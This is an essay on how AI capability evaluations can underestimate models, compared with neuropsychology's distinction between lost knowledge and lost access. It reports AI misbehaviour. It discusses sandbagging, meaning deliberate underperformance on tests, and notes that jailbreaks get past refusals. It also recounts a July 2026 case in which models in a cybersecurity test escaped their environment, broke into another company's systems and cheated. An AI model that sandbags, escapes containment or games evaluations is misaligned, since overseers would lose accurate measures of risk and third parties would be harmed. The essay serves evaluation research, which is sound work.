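# Underelicitation in AI capability evaluations as a problem of access versus storage

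## What a failed capability test can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful at scale, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping a novice make a pathogen. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent nonprofits run them too. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text, including computer code and commands to other programs, one small piece at a time. A high score is a warning. People usually take a low score as reassurance, but how much it should reassure them depends on why the model failed.

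*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that a skill, however impressive, is dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. Models may help more with some obstacles than with others. In one study the guide cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory, models of mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage procedure. Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and in many evaluations the evaluator simply gives the model a fixed set of tasks and counts how many it completes.

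### From a score to a decision

Companies use these results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and what protections to put around it. They usually set a threshold in advance in a written safety policy. A company can release a model below the threshold with ordinary protections. For a model above it, the company must add protections, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft, and may have to withhold the model. A threshold can also be based on something other than a test score, such as the pace of research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which the company crosses when capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's own work plausibly accounts for the change.

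When a decision does depend on a test score, a low score has to support a strong conclusion. Let *s* be the measured score, *T* the threshold, and *c* the best score that anyone could realistically get out of the same model. Luck and cheating aside, *s* cannot exceed *c*. A company that compares *s* with *T* therefore makes a mistake whenever *s* < *T* ≤ *c*, because it judges the model to be below the threshold when somebody outside the company can still get the model to reach it. A test score on its own is a lower bound on *c*, but an upper bound would be more useful for safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, aimed for an upper bound when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mainly to bound the risks from further development.

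Underelicitation is the gap between *s* and *c*, and elicitation is everything an evaluator does to close that gap.

### Weights, prompts and elicitation

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to any input. They contain whatever the model has learned. The prompt is the text the model receives, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents that come with it. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one.

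Sampling means picking each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Temperature controls how random the choice is. Raising it evens out the probabilities, while lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In chain-of-thought, or "thinking", the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Unlike a new prompt or temperature, it changes the weights.

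The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tried to make elicitation more systematic. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. It also includes scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. AISI says the gains can be comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. It also acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, which makes it harder to compare two models' scores.

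METR takes at least a week or two to evaluate a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether it cheated and whether the limit was too tight. Even after this work, the choice of software can still affect scores. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models under its old and new testing frameworks and reports that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the same tasks under the old one.

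### Thirty out of a hundred

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 small programs, each with a security flaw, and asks for a working attack on each. The model succeeds on 30. The company's policy calls for extra safeguards at 50. The 70 failures have at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

The model may never have learned to exploit flaws of these kinds. In that case 30 is the right figure, the risk is as low as it looks, and the test doesn't need fixing. But anyone who has the weights can still try to train the missing skill into the model, so the result is more reassuring for a model that stays on a company's servers than for one whose weights the public can download.

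A model can fail a capability test even though it learned how to do the task, because the evaluator's prompt did not bring the capability out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for this case. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator if the model possesses it but the evaluator does not know which prompt elicits it.

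This can happen unintentionally. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and others that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In the example, the model's real level might be 60, and a stranger could stumble on the prompt that reveals it. Evaluators can search for that level using other prompts, worked examples or fine-tuning. But even after a thousand prompts, the next one might reveal the capability, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues consider it difficult to show that a model does not possess one.

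A shortage of tools or attempts can also produce a score of 30. Suppose two models each break 30 of 100 programs with one attempt per program. The first always breaks the same 30 and never any of the others, so ten attempts per program leave its score at 30. The second has a 30 per cent chance on every program. Its probability of failing ten independent attempts is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent, so with ten attempts per program it will break about 97. An attacker who can see whether an attack worked needs only one success. Real models lie between these extremes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

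Tools matter for a similar reason, since a model that cannot run code has to guess whether its attack works. Attackers can give the model a computer, so the risk is real. The remedy is a better scaffold and a bigger budget. Fine-tuning cannot replace these because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, it does not help to estimate what tools and scaffolds would add.

Some of the 70 may not be attempts at all. The model may have misread the required format and given a sound attack in a form the scoring program could not recognise. An evaluator who reads the transcripts can easily fix that. Or the model may have refused, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. Refusals protect against casual users, but much less against someone with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round them. Greenblatt and colleagues also point to a growing body of work in which methods meant to remove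 dangerous capabilities had often only hidden them. So it makes sense to count refusals as a safeguard and to measure the underlying ability separately, if possible on a version of the model without the refusal training.

Finally, the model may have held back on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A developer could also make a model sandbag, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from testers. Sandbagging is the most damaging explanation because it casts doubt on every other result from the same model, including a repeat of the test with a better prompt. Evaluators then have to look for evidence beyond the score. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR judge strategic underperformance unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

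### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model can fail a capability test because it never learned the skill, which is a storage failure, or because it learned the skill but did not retrieve it, which is an access failure. Neuropsychologists have used this distinction since the 1970s. For example, if a patient cannot say what a drawing of a camel shows, a degenerative disease may have destroyed what she knew about camels, including their humps and their name. Or a stroke may have left that knowledge intact but damaged her access to it. She gives no answer in either case, but therapy can aim to restore lost access, whereas she would have to relearn lost knowledge. Clinicians have proposed several signs for telling the two apart, and have argued over them ever since.

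The comparison is imperfect because a clinician can safely assume that a sixty-year-old once knew what a camel is, but an evaluator can't assume that a model ever had the ability being tested. When a model begins to succeed after fine-tuning, it is often unclear whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid this problem by using password-locked models, which are trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a set string. The researchers therefore know the ability is there before they try to elicit it.

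### Testing in late 2026

The models under test have become very capable. METR measures their capability by time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to the end of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports the latest results. It covers tests of public models on more open-ended tasks and on tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

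For much of the year, the strongest models were hard to measure with the available tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours in March, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR's older test set had few tasks left that separated strong models from stronger ones. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

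The unit is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In addition, METR's human times come mostly from successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for the failed ones raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's figure.

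Thorough elicitation has also become dangerous. According to CSIS, in July 2026 models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Evaluators who give a model every tool and a generous budget now need secure containment, and they have to check high scores as well as low ones.

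The remaining failures are most pronounced in work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America describes two examples from the November report. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, although models have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above" it with newer ones such as Opus 5.5. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. People disagree about what the gap means, and the 70 failed programs suggest why the disagreement is hard to settle. With software, an evaluator can run ten attempts and use a program to find the one that works. Picking the best of ten evaluation designs takes much the same judgement as designing a good one, and the model may lack that judgement.

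## The view that behaviour can separate lost access from lost storage

In the 1970s two British neuropsychologists, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice, began to argue that a patient's errors can show whether knowledge has been lost or has only become hard to reach. They meant semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of words and things, such as what a camel is and what it looks like. The clinician records what the patient gets right and wrong, on which occasions, and with what kind of help.

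Early researchers, including Warrington in 1975, aimed to show that brain damage can impair semantic memory while largely sparing perception, speech and memory for events. They did not try to separate destroyed knowledge from blocked access to it. A later book chapter, *Semantic refractory access disorders* (2009), describes storage deficits as stable losses of particular items and access deficits as temporary. It counts a failure as an access deficit only if the fault lies in unstable activation within the knowledge system itself, so a patient who cannot recognise a drawing of a camel because of poor eyesight does not have one.

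### Five signs

Warrington and Shallice described a case of lost access in a 1979 paper, *Semantic Access Dyslexia*. Their patient, A.R., had great difficulty reading printed words aloud but could often judge something about the meaning of a word A.R. couldn't read. A spoken hint related to the word's meaning made A.R. more likely to read it.

Five years later, in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, Warrington and Shallice (1984) restated what they had called the hallmarks of a degraded store, listing three: the patient responds to the same item in the same way each time, specific information is more vulnerable than general information, and rare words are affected much more than common ones. The list did not include cues or the rate of presentation. Shallice combined these two with the other three in his 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, and later writers usually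 discuss all five.

| Sign | Damaged store | Impaired access |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same items fail every time | An item can fail on one test and succeed on the next |
| Frequency | Rare items fail much more than common ones | Frequency makes little difference |
| General and specific knowledge | The patient knows that a camel is an animal, but not that it has a hump | Specific knowledge is at no special risk |
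| Cues and priming | Hints help little | Hints often bring out the answer |
| Presentation rate | Extra time between items makes no difference | Extra time improves performance |

The simplest argument is from consistency. If disease has destroyed a patient's knowledge of camels but spared her knowledge of spoons, she should fail on camels and succeed on spoons on both Monday and Friday. If she still has both but retrieves them unreliably, the items she gets right might change between the two days. The direction of change also matters, because a degenerative disease can turn a success into a failure but should not turn a failure into a success without relearning.

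The argument from word frequency assumes that someone who has met the word "book" many thousands of times has a stronger or more widely spread record of it than of "accordion". Partial damage to these records would then tend to destroy "accordion" first. *Semantic dementia*, a clinical review of the degenerative disease of that name, uses these two words to illustrate the familiarity effect that doctors often see in patients. A retrieval fault that occurs at random moments should affect common and rare words alike, although critics reply that common words may also be easier to retrieve.

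General knowledge should survive partial damage to the store for a similar reason. Nearly everything a person knows about camels supports the judgement that a camel is an animal, as does much of what she knows about horses and cows. Much less supports the judgement that a camel has a hump. Details should therefore be lost first as the store decays, and patients with semantic dementia do call a harp an "instrument". If the store is intact and only retrieval fails, general and specific information should disappear and return together.

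A cue such as the first sound of a word rarely contains enough information to give away the answer. It can help a patient whose brain still holds the word, by favouring it over competing words, but it should do little for someone who has lost the word. Clinicians use such cues at the bedside. According to the same review, a person with Alzheimer's disease who cannot name an object may be able to when given the first letter or a choice of three words, whereas someone with semantic dementia will not. Priming works similarly, but uses a related word or picture shown beforehand.

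*Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* (Thompson, Robson and colleagues, 2015) describes patients with semantic aphasia, an impaired use of conceptual knowledge after a stroke. Correct cues help these patients, but misleading cues, such as an "l" (for "lion") given with a picture of a tiger, hinder them. This suggests that the patients still have stored knowledge of both animals but have trouble selecting between them.

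The last sign, presentation rate, comes from the idea of refractoriness. A nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again for a moment. Similarly, in some access patients, a concept or group of related concepts seems to become unavailable for a while after use. A longer pause before the next question gives the concept time to recover, but it does not help if the disease has destroyed the concept.

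### Why the signs are stronger together

Any one of these signs can have another explanation. A patient may fail the same ten items twice because those items are hard, and may do better after a pause because she was tired. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, acknowledges several such problems with conclusions drawn from single patients: one task may demand more than another, people differ before their injuries, and brains reorganise afterwards. He recommends looking for dissociations, in which a patient does far worse on one task than on another and ideally performs normally on the better one.

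Two patients with opposite dissociations are more convincing still. Warrington and Shallice (1984) applied this reasoning to kinds of knowledge. Their patients could identify objects but not animals or foods, while an earlier patient, V.E.R., understood the names of animals, plants and foods better than those of objects. A difference in difficulty between the categories cannot explain both patterns, because the harder category should be harder for everyone.

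The same reasoning applies to the five signs. Suppose one patient fails on the same rare words every day, however long she has between questions. Another fails on different words each day, whether common or rare, and improves with a pause. The second patient cannot be just a milder case of the first, because she is more sensitive to timing and less sensitive to frequency. There is also no obvious reason for these features to occur together unless a single underlying cause produces them. If they do occur together in patient after patient, that is good evidence for two kinds of deficit, even if each sign alone is open to doubt.

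The clinical groups fit this expectation fairly well. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* reports that patients with semantic aphasia are inconsistent from item to item and respond strongly to cues, as expected if they have lost access. They also tend to have trouble with planning and control. According to the same article, the patients in the original storage studies probably had semantic dementia, which destroys the neurons and connections that hold the knowledge.

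### Two patients and forty drawings

The 1984 study shows how the method works in practice. Warrington and Shallice examined four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. Two spoke fluently enough for detailed testing: J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics undergraduate, and S.B.Y., a 48-year-old naval officer.

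The researchers first had to rule out simpler explanations. Both men did well on tests of visual perception, such as matching photographs of the same object taken from usual and unusual angles. When J.B.R. was asked to mime using real objects and foods placed in front of him, he succeeded with 65 per cent of the objects but only 20 per cent of the foods. He showed the same gap when he described pictures, so a shortage of words could not explain it.

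To measure consistency, Warrington and Shallice showed each man 40 line drawings, mostly of objects, and asked him to name or describe them. Later they asked him to define the same items from their spoken names. Three judges scored the answers and gave no credit for naming only the general category. J.B.R. repeated the picture test later the same day, and S.B.Y. repeated both tests a little over a week later. Both men had such severe amnesia that they probably did not repeat answers from memory of the first session.

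The percentage of correct answers cannot show whether a patient is consistent, because he could score 50 per cent twice on completely different items. Warrington and Shallice therefore used the contingency coefficient:

C = √(χ² / (χ² + n))

*n* is the number of items, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the results depart from those expected if the two tests were independent.

Suppose a patient identifies 20 of 40 drawings on each of two tests. He gets 16 right both times, 16 wrong both times, four right only on the first test and four right only on the second. If the results of the two tests were unrelated, one would expect ten drawings in each of these four groups, so each actual count differs from the expected count by six. χ² is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the expected count, or 4 × 36/10 = 14.4. C is then √(14.4/(40 + 14.4)), or about 0.51.

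If no drawing had changed, χ² would have been 40 and C would have been √(40/80), or 0.71, the highest value possible with four groups. With ten drawings in every group, C would have been zero. The patient would have scored 20 out of 40 on each test in all three cases.

J.B.R. identified 68 per cent of the drawings both times, with a C of 0.61. S.B.Y. identified about half, with a C of 0.48 for drawings and 0.33 for spoken names. All three values were statistically significant. Together with the percentages, these values imply that J.B.R.'s result changed between the two tests on only about four of the 40 drawings, compared with 17 or 18 expected by chance. S.B.Y.'s result changed on about nine drawings and 13 spoken names, compared with about 20 expected by chance in each case.

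J.B.R.'s results look like a stable loss. S.B.Y.'s results with spoken names are more mixed, because about a third of them changed within two weeks. A significant C shows that the failures are not random, but not that every failed item is missing from the store. Some of S.B.Y.'s failures may well have been failures of access.

Warrington and Shallice calculated C only when both scores lay between 20 and 80 per cent, because a patient who scores near either extreme looks consistent whatever the cause. Someone who gets 39 of 40 items right on both tests must give the same result on at least 38 of them, and C then depends entirely on whether both errors fall on the same item.

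The rule is sensible, but it removed the most interesting results from the analysis. In a second experiment with 96 coloured pictures, J.B.R. identified 90 per cent of the objects but only 6 per cent of the animals and plants. S.B.Y. identified 75 per cent of the objects and none of the living things. Their knowledge of living things seemed the most impaired, but it was too poor to test for consistency. Warrington and Shallice accept that their argument from consistency strictly covers only objects.

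### What the other signs added

The case that stored knowledge of living things was damaged has to rest largely on the survival of general knowledge. In the second experiment, S.B.Y. could not adequately define the name of a single animal or plant, but he gave the right general category for 75 per cent of them, describing a duck, for example, as "an animal". J.B.R. defined 8 per cent and gave the category for 90 per cent. On another list of living things, J.B.R. defined 10 to 15 per cent and gave the category for only 50 to 63 per cent. General information survived better than detail on both lists, but the size of the difference depended on the words used.

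The frequency effect appeared when the two men defined long lists of words. J.B.R. defined 89 per cent of common concrete words, which name things one can see or touch, and 65 per cent of rarer ones. For abstract words, the figures were 93 and 71 per cent. S.B.Y. defined 76 per cent of common concrete words and 50 per cent of rarer ones, but 91 per cent of common abstract words and 94 per cent of rarer ones. He could explain "malice" and "caution", but described a cabbage as a material usually made from an animal. Frequency seems to have mattered for him only where his knowledge was impaired, as expected if a decaying store loses rare words first.

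Both men failed consistently on particular drawings, and S.B.Y. also did so on particular spoken names, but the items failed as drawings were often not the ones failed as names, which could have counted against the storage diagnosis. J.B.R.'s C between drawings and names was only 0.26, which was not significant. Across the two men and three experiments, four of five such comparisons showed no significant agreement. If S.B.Y. can recognise a drawing of an umbrella but cannot define the word, one might conclude that he still knows what an umbrella is and has trouble getting from the word to that knowledge.

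Warrington and Shallice concluded instead that the brain has separate stores for visual and verbal knowledge, and that the infection had damaged both. They thought so because each kind of failure was stable, so that a patient could consistently know an object from its picture and consistently fail to know it from its name. This explanation is reasonable, but they could not reach the diagnosis from the pattern of errors alone. They also needed a view about how many stores there are.

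### Timing and repetition

The 1984 study did not vary the time between questions, but Warrington and Lisa Cipolotti did in a 1996 paper, *Word Comprehension: The Distinction Between Refractory and Storage Impairments*. They asked six patients to point to the picture that matched a spoken word, and varied the time between each response and the next word. Two patients did better with a longer interval, and their errors moved from item to item. The other four did not improve with the extra time, tended to fail on the same items, and did worse on rare words. This is the strongest piece of evidence for the view, because the same task separated the two groups on several signs.

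Researchers later made the effect easier to detect by repeating a small set of related pictures over several rounds. The patient might see a camel, a horse, a cow and a goat, and be asked to point to the camel on one trial and the horse on the next. She has to choose the camel, then suppress it, then choose it again. Repetition helps healthy people, but access patients become less accurate from round to round, even though the questions are no harder and they have already answered some correctly. Those earlier correct answers are important evidence that the knowledge was still stored, since nobody can retrieve knowledge that has already gone.

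Thompson and colleagues point out that most earlier studies examined single cases or small groups chosen because their performance declined over repeated rounds. Such studies show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or how reliably it occurs with the other signs. Thompson and colleagues therefore tested 13 patients with semantic aphasia and eight with Wernicke's aphasia, a stroke disorder in which speech is fluent but comprehension is poor, without selecting them for the effect. Both groups had trouble understanding, but repetition harmed the performance only of patients with prefrontal damage. A decline over rounds is therefore good evidence of an access problem, but a patient whose score stays steady may still have one.

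Storage and access problems can also occur in the same person. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients with semantic dementia who failed on particular items both when naming them and when matching them by meaning. The study treats those items as lost. The patients then saw photographs of other items, which they still knew, for either 300 or 20 milliseconds. Naming accuracy fell sharply at the shorter exposure, and by more than in a comparison group with Alzheimer's disease. The sample is small, and a 20-millisecond exposure tests vision as well as retrieval. Still, the design is a useful correction to the early papers because the diagnosis applies to each item rather than to the whole patient.

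### A score for the clinic

Roncero, Nikelski and colleagues (2020), in *The semantic storage loss score*, turned part of this reasoning into a measurement clinics can make. They studied primary progressive aphasia, a group of degenerative diseases that affect language first. Nearly all patients have trouble naming objects, so this difficulty alone cannot show whether a patient has lost the underlying knowledge.

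The score is the average of three parts. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low score suggests lost knowledge. The patient first names a series of pictures. For each one she misses, the examiner gives the first two sounds of the word. The first part is the proportion of these pictures she can then name. For the items she still cannot name, she hears the word and tries to point to the right picture among several from the same category. The second part is the proportion she gets right. If she misses 20 pictures, names five of them with a cue and points correctly to six of the remaining 15, these parts are 0.25 and 0.40. The third part uses the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of general cognition, to account for how far her difficulties reflect overall decline.

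Roncero and colleagues tested 28 patients, and the five with the semantic variant of the disease had the lowest scores. That result is partly circular, because doctors diagnose the semantic variant partly from poor naming and understanding of single words, which the score also measures. Brain scans provided a more independent check. Low scores predicted reduced metabolism in the anterior temporal lobe, which many researchers regard as central to storing concepts. The relationship also held among the 12 patients with the logopenic variant, whose diagnosis does not depend on a loss of word meaning.

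The score also treats inconsistency differently from the 1984 study. Warrington and Shallice looked for consistency over time within one kind of test, and when pictures and words gave different results, they inferred two damaged stores. Roncero and colleagues look for consistency between tasks. If a patient cannot name an object but can point to it, they count that as evidence that she still has the concept.

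### What it offers an evaluator

An outside evaluator may be able to see only an AI model's answers, not its weights. Warrington and Shallice's approach is meant to distinguish lost access from lost storage using answers alone. The evaluator could repeat the failed tasks, give hints, compare common material with rare, and ask general questions where specific ones had failed. Most of these tests are inexpensive to run.

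The two hypothetical models each break 30 of 100 programs. One always breaks the same 30, so its C over two runs would be 0.71. The other has a 30 per cent chance of breaking each program, so its C would be close to zero. By the clinical reasoning, the consistent model probably lacks what it needs to break the other 70 programs, and its low score is a fair measure of its ability. By the same reasoning, the inconsistent model has the ability but uses it unreliably, so the evaluator should keep trying to elicit it before anyone relies on the score.

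Evaluators could learn a great deal about a language model by running a test twice, if the signs mean the same thing in a model as Warrington and Shallice took them to mean in a patient. Other neuropsychologists doubted that Warrington and Shallice had established this even for patients.

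## The view that the signs need a theory of how the system works

In 1993 the cognitive neuropsychologists Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza published a critique of the signs. They thought the distinction between lost access and lost storage might prove exciting and useful, but they found the reported error patterns weak. They also argued that a clinician cannot draw the distinction without taking a position on how memory works, because any rule for sorting patients by their performance already depends on a theory.

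Part of the dispute was about data. Rapp and Caramazza objected that researchers had not tested supposed storage patients for signs of impaired access, or supposed access patients for signs of a damaged store, and that some patients fitted neither set of signs. Better studies could answer this objection, and Warrington and Cipolotti made a start in 1996 by giving all six of their patients the same task. Studying more patients helps less with the argument about theory, because sorting patients by a rule that depends on an assumption about memory does not test whether the assumption is true.

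Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar results. In their 1984 study, Warrington and Shallice attributed the mismatch between pictures and names to damage to two separate stores. Thirty years later, *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reported a similar mismatch between words and pictures, and took it as a sign that the patients still had the knowledge but could not reach it. Warrington and Shallice had better evidence because they repeated their tests, but the two conclusions also rest on different assumptions about memory.

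### From repeated failure to lost knowledge

The argument is easier to judge with one sign worked out in full. A patient fails to identify a camel on Monday and again on Friday, and the clinician concludes that she has lost her knowledge of camels. That conclusion takes five assumptions:

1. Memory holds a separate record for each item, and the record is either present or absent.
2. Nobody can give the right answer without the record, whether by guessing or by working it out from other knowledge.
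3. A lost record does not return between tests.
4. When the record is present, retrieval fails at random, with the same probability for every item and independently on each occasion.
5. Nothing else causes failures, such as poor eyesight or a misunderstood instruction.

The first three imply that a patient who has lost the record will fail every time. To infer from repeated failure that the record is lost, the clinician also needs the last two. If retrieval of a stored item fails half the time, the patient has a 25 per cent chance of failing on it twice in a row but only about a 3 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures are much better explained by a lost record.

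Clinicians can check some of these assumptions. Warrington and Shallice, for example, tested both men's vision, which addresses part of the fifth. The fourth is much harder to check, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

Suppose a patient still has all 40 records, but retrieves 20 of them 95 per cent of the time and the other 20 only 5 per cent of the time. If she is tested twice, she will score about 20 each time. About 18 items will be right both times, about 18 will be wrong both times, and only about four will change. The contingency coefficient, *C*, comes to about 0.63, slightly more than the 0.61 that Warrington and Shallice found for J.B.R. Her results would look like a clear case of lost storage even though all 40 records are intact.

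The general relationship is simple. If each item has its own fixed probability of success, *p*, and the two tests are independent, the expected correlation between the results is

φ = Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Here *m* and Var(*p*) are the mean and variance of *p* across all the items. For a large set of items, *C* is φ/√(1 + φ²). In the example, φ is 0.2025/0.25, or 0.81, which gives the *C* of 0.63. So *C* measures how much the items differ in their chances of success but contains no information about why.

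The opposite mistake is possible if the first assumption is wrong and memory records can weaken by degrees. Suppose disease has weakened all 40 records until each one yields an answer half the time. All the items then have the same *p*, so Var(*p*) and *C* are both zero, and the patient's errors will fall on different items from test to test. A clinician would diagnose impaired access, although all the damage is in the store.

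### When knowledge and retrieval share connections

Psychologists who model the mind with artificial neural networks make a stronger claim, that storage and access are not sharply distinct. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* traces the sharp distinction to the digital computer, which many cognitive psychologists of the period used as their model of the mind. A computer stores a file in one place and uses a separate program to fetch it, so the file can survive when the program breaks.

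A neural network has no such division. It consists of many simple units that pass activity to one another through connections of different strengths, and learning changes those strengths. Its knowledge of camels is a pattern of activity across many units, most of which also take part in its knowledge of horses. When it recalls something about camels, activity spreads through the same connections that learning changed.

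As a crude example, suppose a patient can say that a camel has a hump only if the "hump" unit receives a total input of at least 6. Before the disease, ten connections each supply 1. If the disease destroys four of them, the total is exactly 6, and small random variations determine whether she finds the answer on a particular day. If it destroys five, she fails every time unless a hint adds 2. Permanent damage to the store can therefore produce inconsistency at one stage and a response to cues at the next, and clinicians treat both as signs of impaired access.

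Now suppose all ten connections are healthy, but the patient cannot suppress a rival idea, perhaps a horse's mane, which subtracts 5. The total is again 5, so she fails every time, although she has lost nothing. The same hint helps her.

Someone who could count the connections would know which of these things had happened, so that part of the distinction holds. But it isn't obvious whether a patient with five of the ten connections still "has" the knowledge that camels have humps.

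The blurring of access and storage affects how researchers interpret their own models. *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* describes a simulation of Alzheimer's disease that progressively damages the links in a network of associated words. The simulation matched some odd features of patients' performance, and its designers took this as support for an access deficit because damaged links make the network harder to navigate. But the links also store the network's knowledge of how words are related, so one could cite the same simulation as support for a storage deficit.

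Recovered memories are also ambiguous evidence about whether a loss was in access or storage. After a head injury, some people cannot recall events from the months before it but later recover many of those memories. James McClelland and David Rumelhart discussed this kind of amnesia in a 1986 chapter. The recovery suggests a loss of access, since a destroyed record could not return. In a network, though, temporarily weakening the connections would also make memories vanish and come back, even though the fault would be in the store.

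Network models can also make the distinction more exact, provided that the modeller says which part has failed. Stephen Gotts and David Plaut did this in 2002 for patients who do better with longer pauses. Connections between nerve cells transmit more weakly for a short time after use, and the brain has chemical systems that normally boost the signal. In Gotts and Plaut's account, damage to the cells that encode knowledge causes a storage deficit, while damage to the chemical systems leaves the knowledge in place but makes recently used concepts hard to activate, which is why a pause helps. A patient can have some of both kinds of damage, so the account can accommodate the mixed cases that Rapp and Caramazza raised, but this also means that a mixed case cannot count against it.

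*Concepts, Control, and Context* (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018) describes a more ambitious network, built on an earlier model. In the earlier model, a central layer, the hub, linked the names, descriptions and visual features of 48 objects, and removing the hub's connections a few at a time reproduced the errors of semantic dementia. Hoffman and colleagues added a memory for recent context and a control mechanism that strengthens weak associations when a task calls for them. When they damaged the knowledge and the control mechanism separately, the results closely resembled those of patients with semantic dementia and semantic aphasia, respectively. The model shows that these two kinds of damage could produce the two disorders, but because the modellers built in a separate control mechanism, it can't show that the brain has one.

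A network's errors also do not always reveal what kind of damage it has. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* compares several ways of damaging two existing models. Different kinds of damage led to different errors in a model of semantic knowledge, but not in the other model. The effects of damage depended more than one might expect on the training patterns. Even two networks built on similar principles can therefore differ in whether the clinical signs work, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the signs from one system to another.

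### One group of patients, different signs

The best evidence that the signs depend on the task comes from comparisons of semantic dementia with semantic aphasia. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* reports tests of 15 patients with semantic dementia, 10 with semantic aphasia and 12 healthy people. The researchers chose 86 pictures to separate several influences on performance. Unusual members of a category tend to be less familiar, for example, so they chose sets of items that were equally familiar but differed in how typical they were. They also included pairs such as cheddar and brie, where British participants knew one cheese better than the other.

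Patients named the pictures, sorted them into categories and matched them to spoken words. In a fourth task, they listed as many animals, boats or words beginning with F as they could in a minute.

By the original criteria, familiarity should matter a great deal in semantic dementia and very little in semantic aphasia. Earlier tests had fit this pattern, with the semantic aphasia patients naming about a third of the pictures whether or not the objects were familiar. But when patients had to give specific names, such as "cheddar", familiarity affected both groups about equally. When they sorted pictures into categories such as animals and plants, familiarity made no difference to either group.

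Comparing general with more specific knowledge was not much better for telling the two disorders apart. Both groups did worse when naming, sorting or matching required finer distinctions. They differed only on the listing task, where patients with semantic dementia had more trouble with birds and boats than with animals and vehicles, relative to healthy people, while those with semantic aphasia were equally poor at both.

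The study explains these results with two interacting systems. A hub in the anterior temporal lobes holds knowledge, and a control system in frontal and parietal regions directs activity towards whatever the task requires. Semantic dementia damages the hub, while semantic aphasia damages the control system, which makes activity in the hub noisy. Either kind of damage can cause an item to be confused with similar ones. The details that set it apart are affected first, especially if the item is unfamiliar. So patients with either disorder should sometimes show the frequency effect and the loss of specific knowledge.

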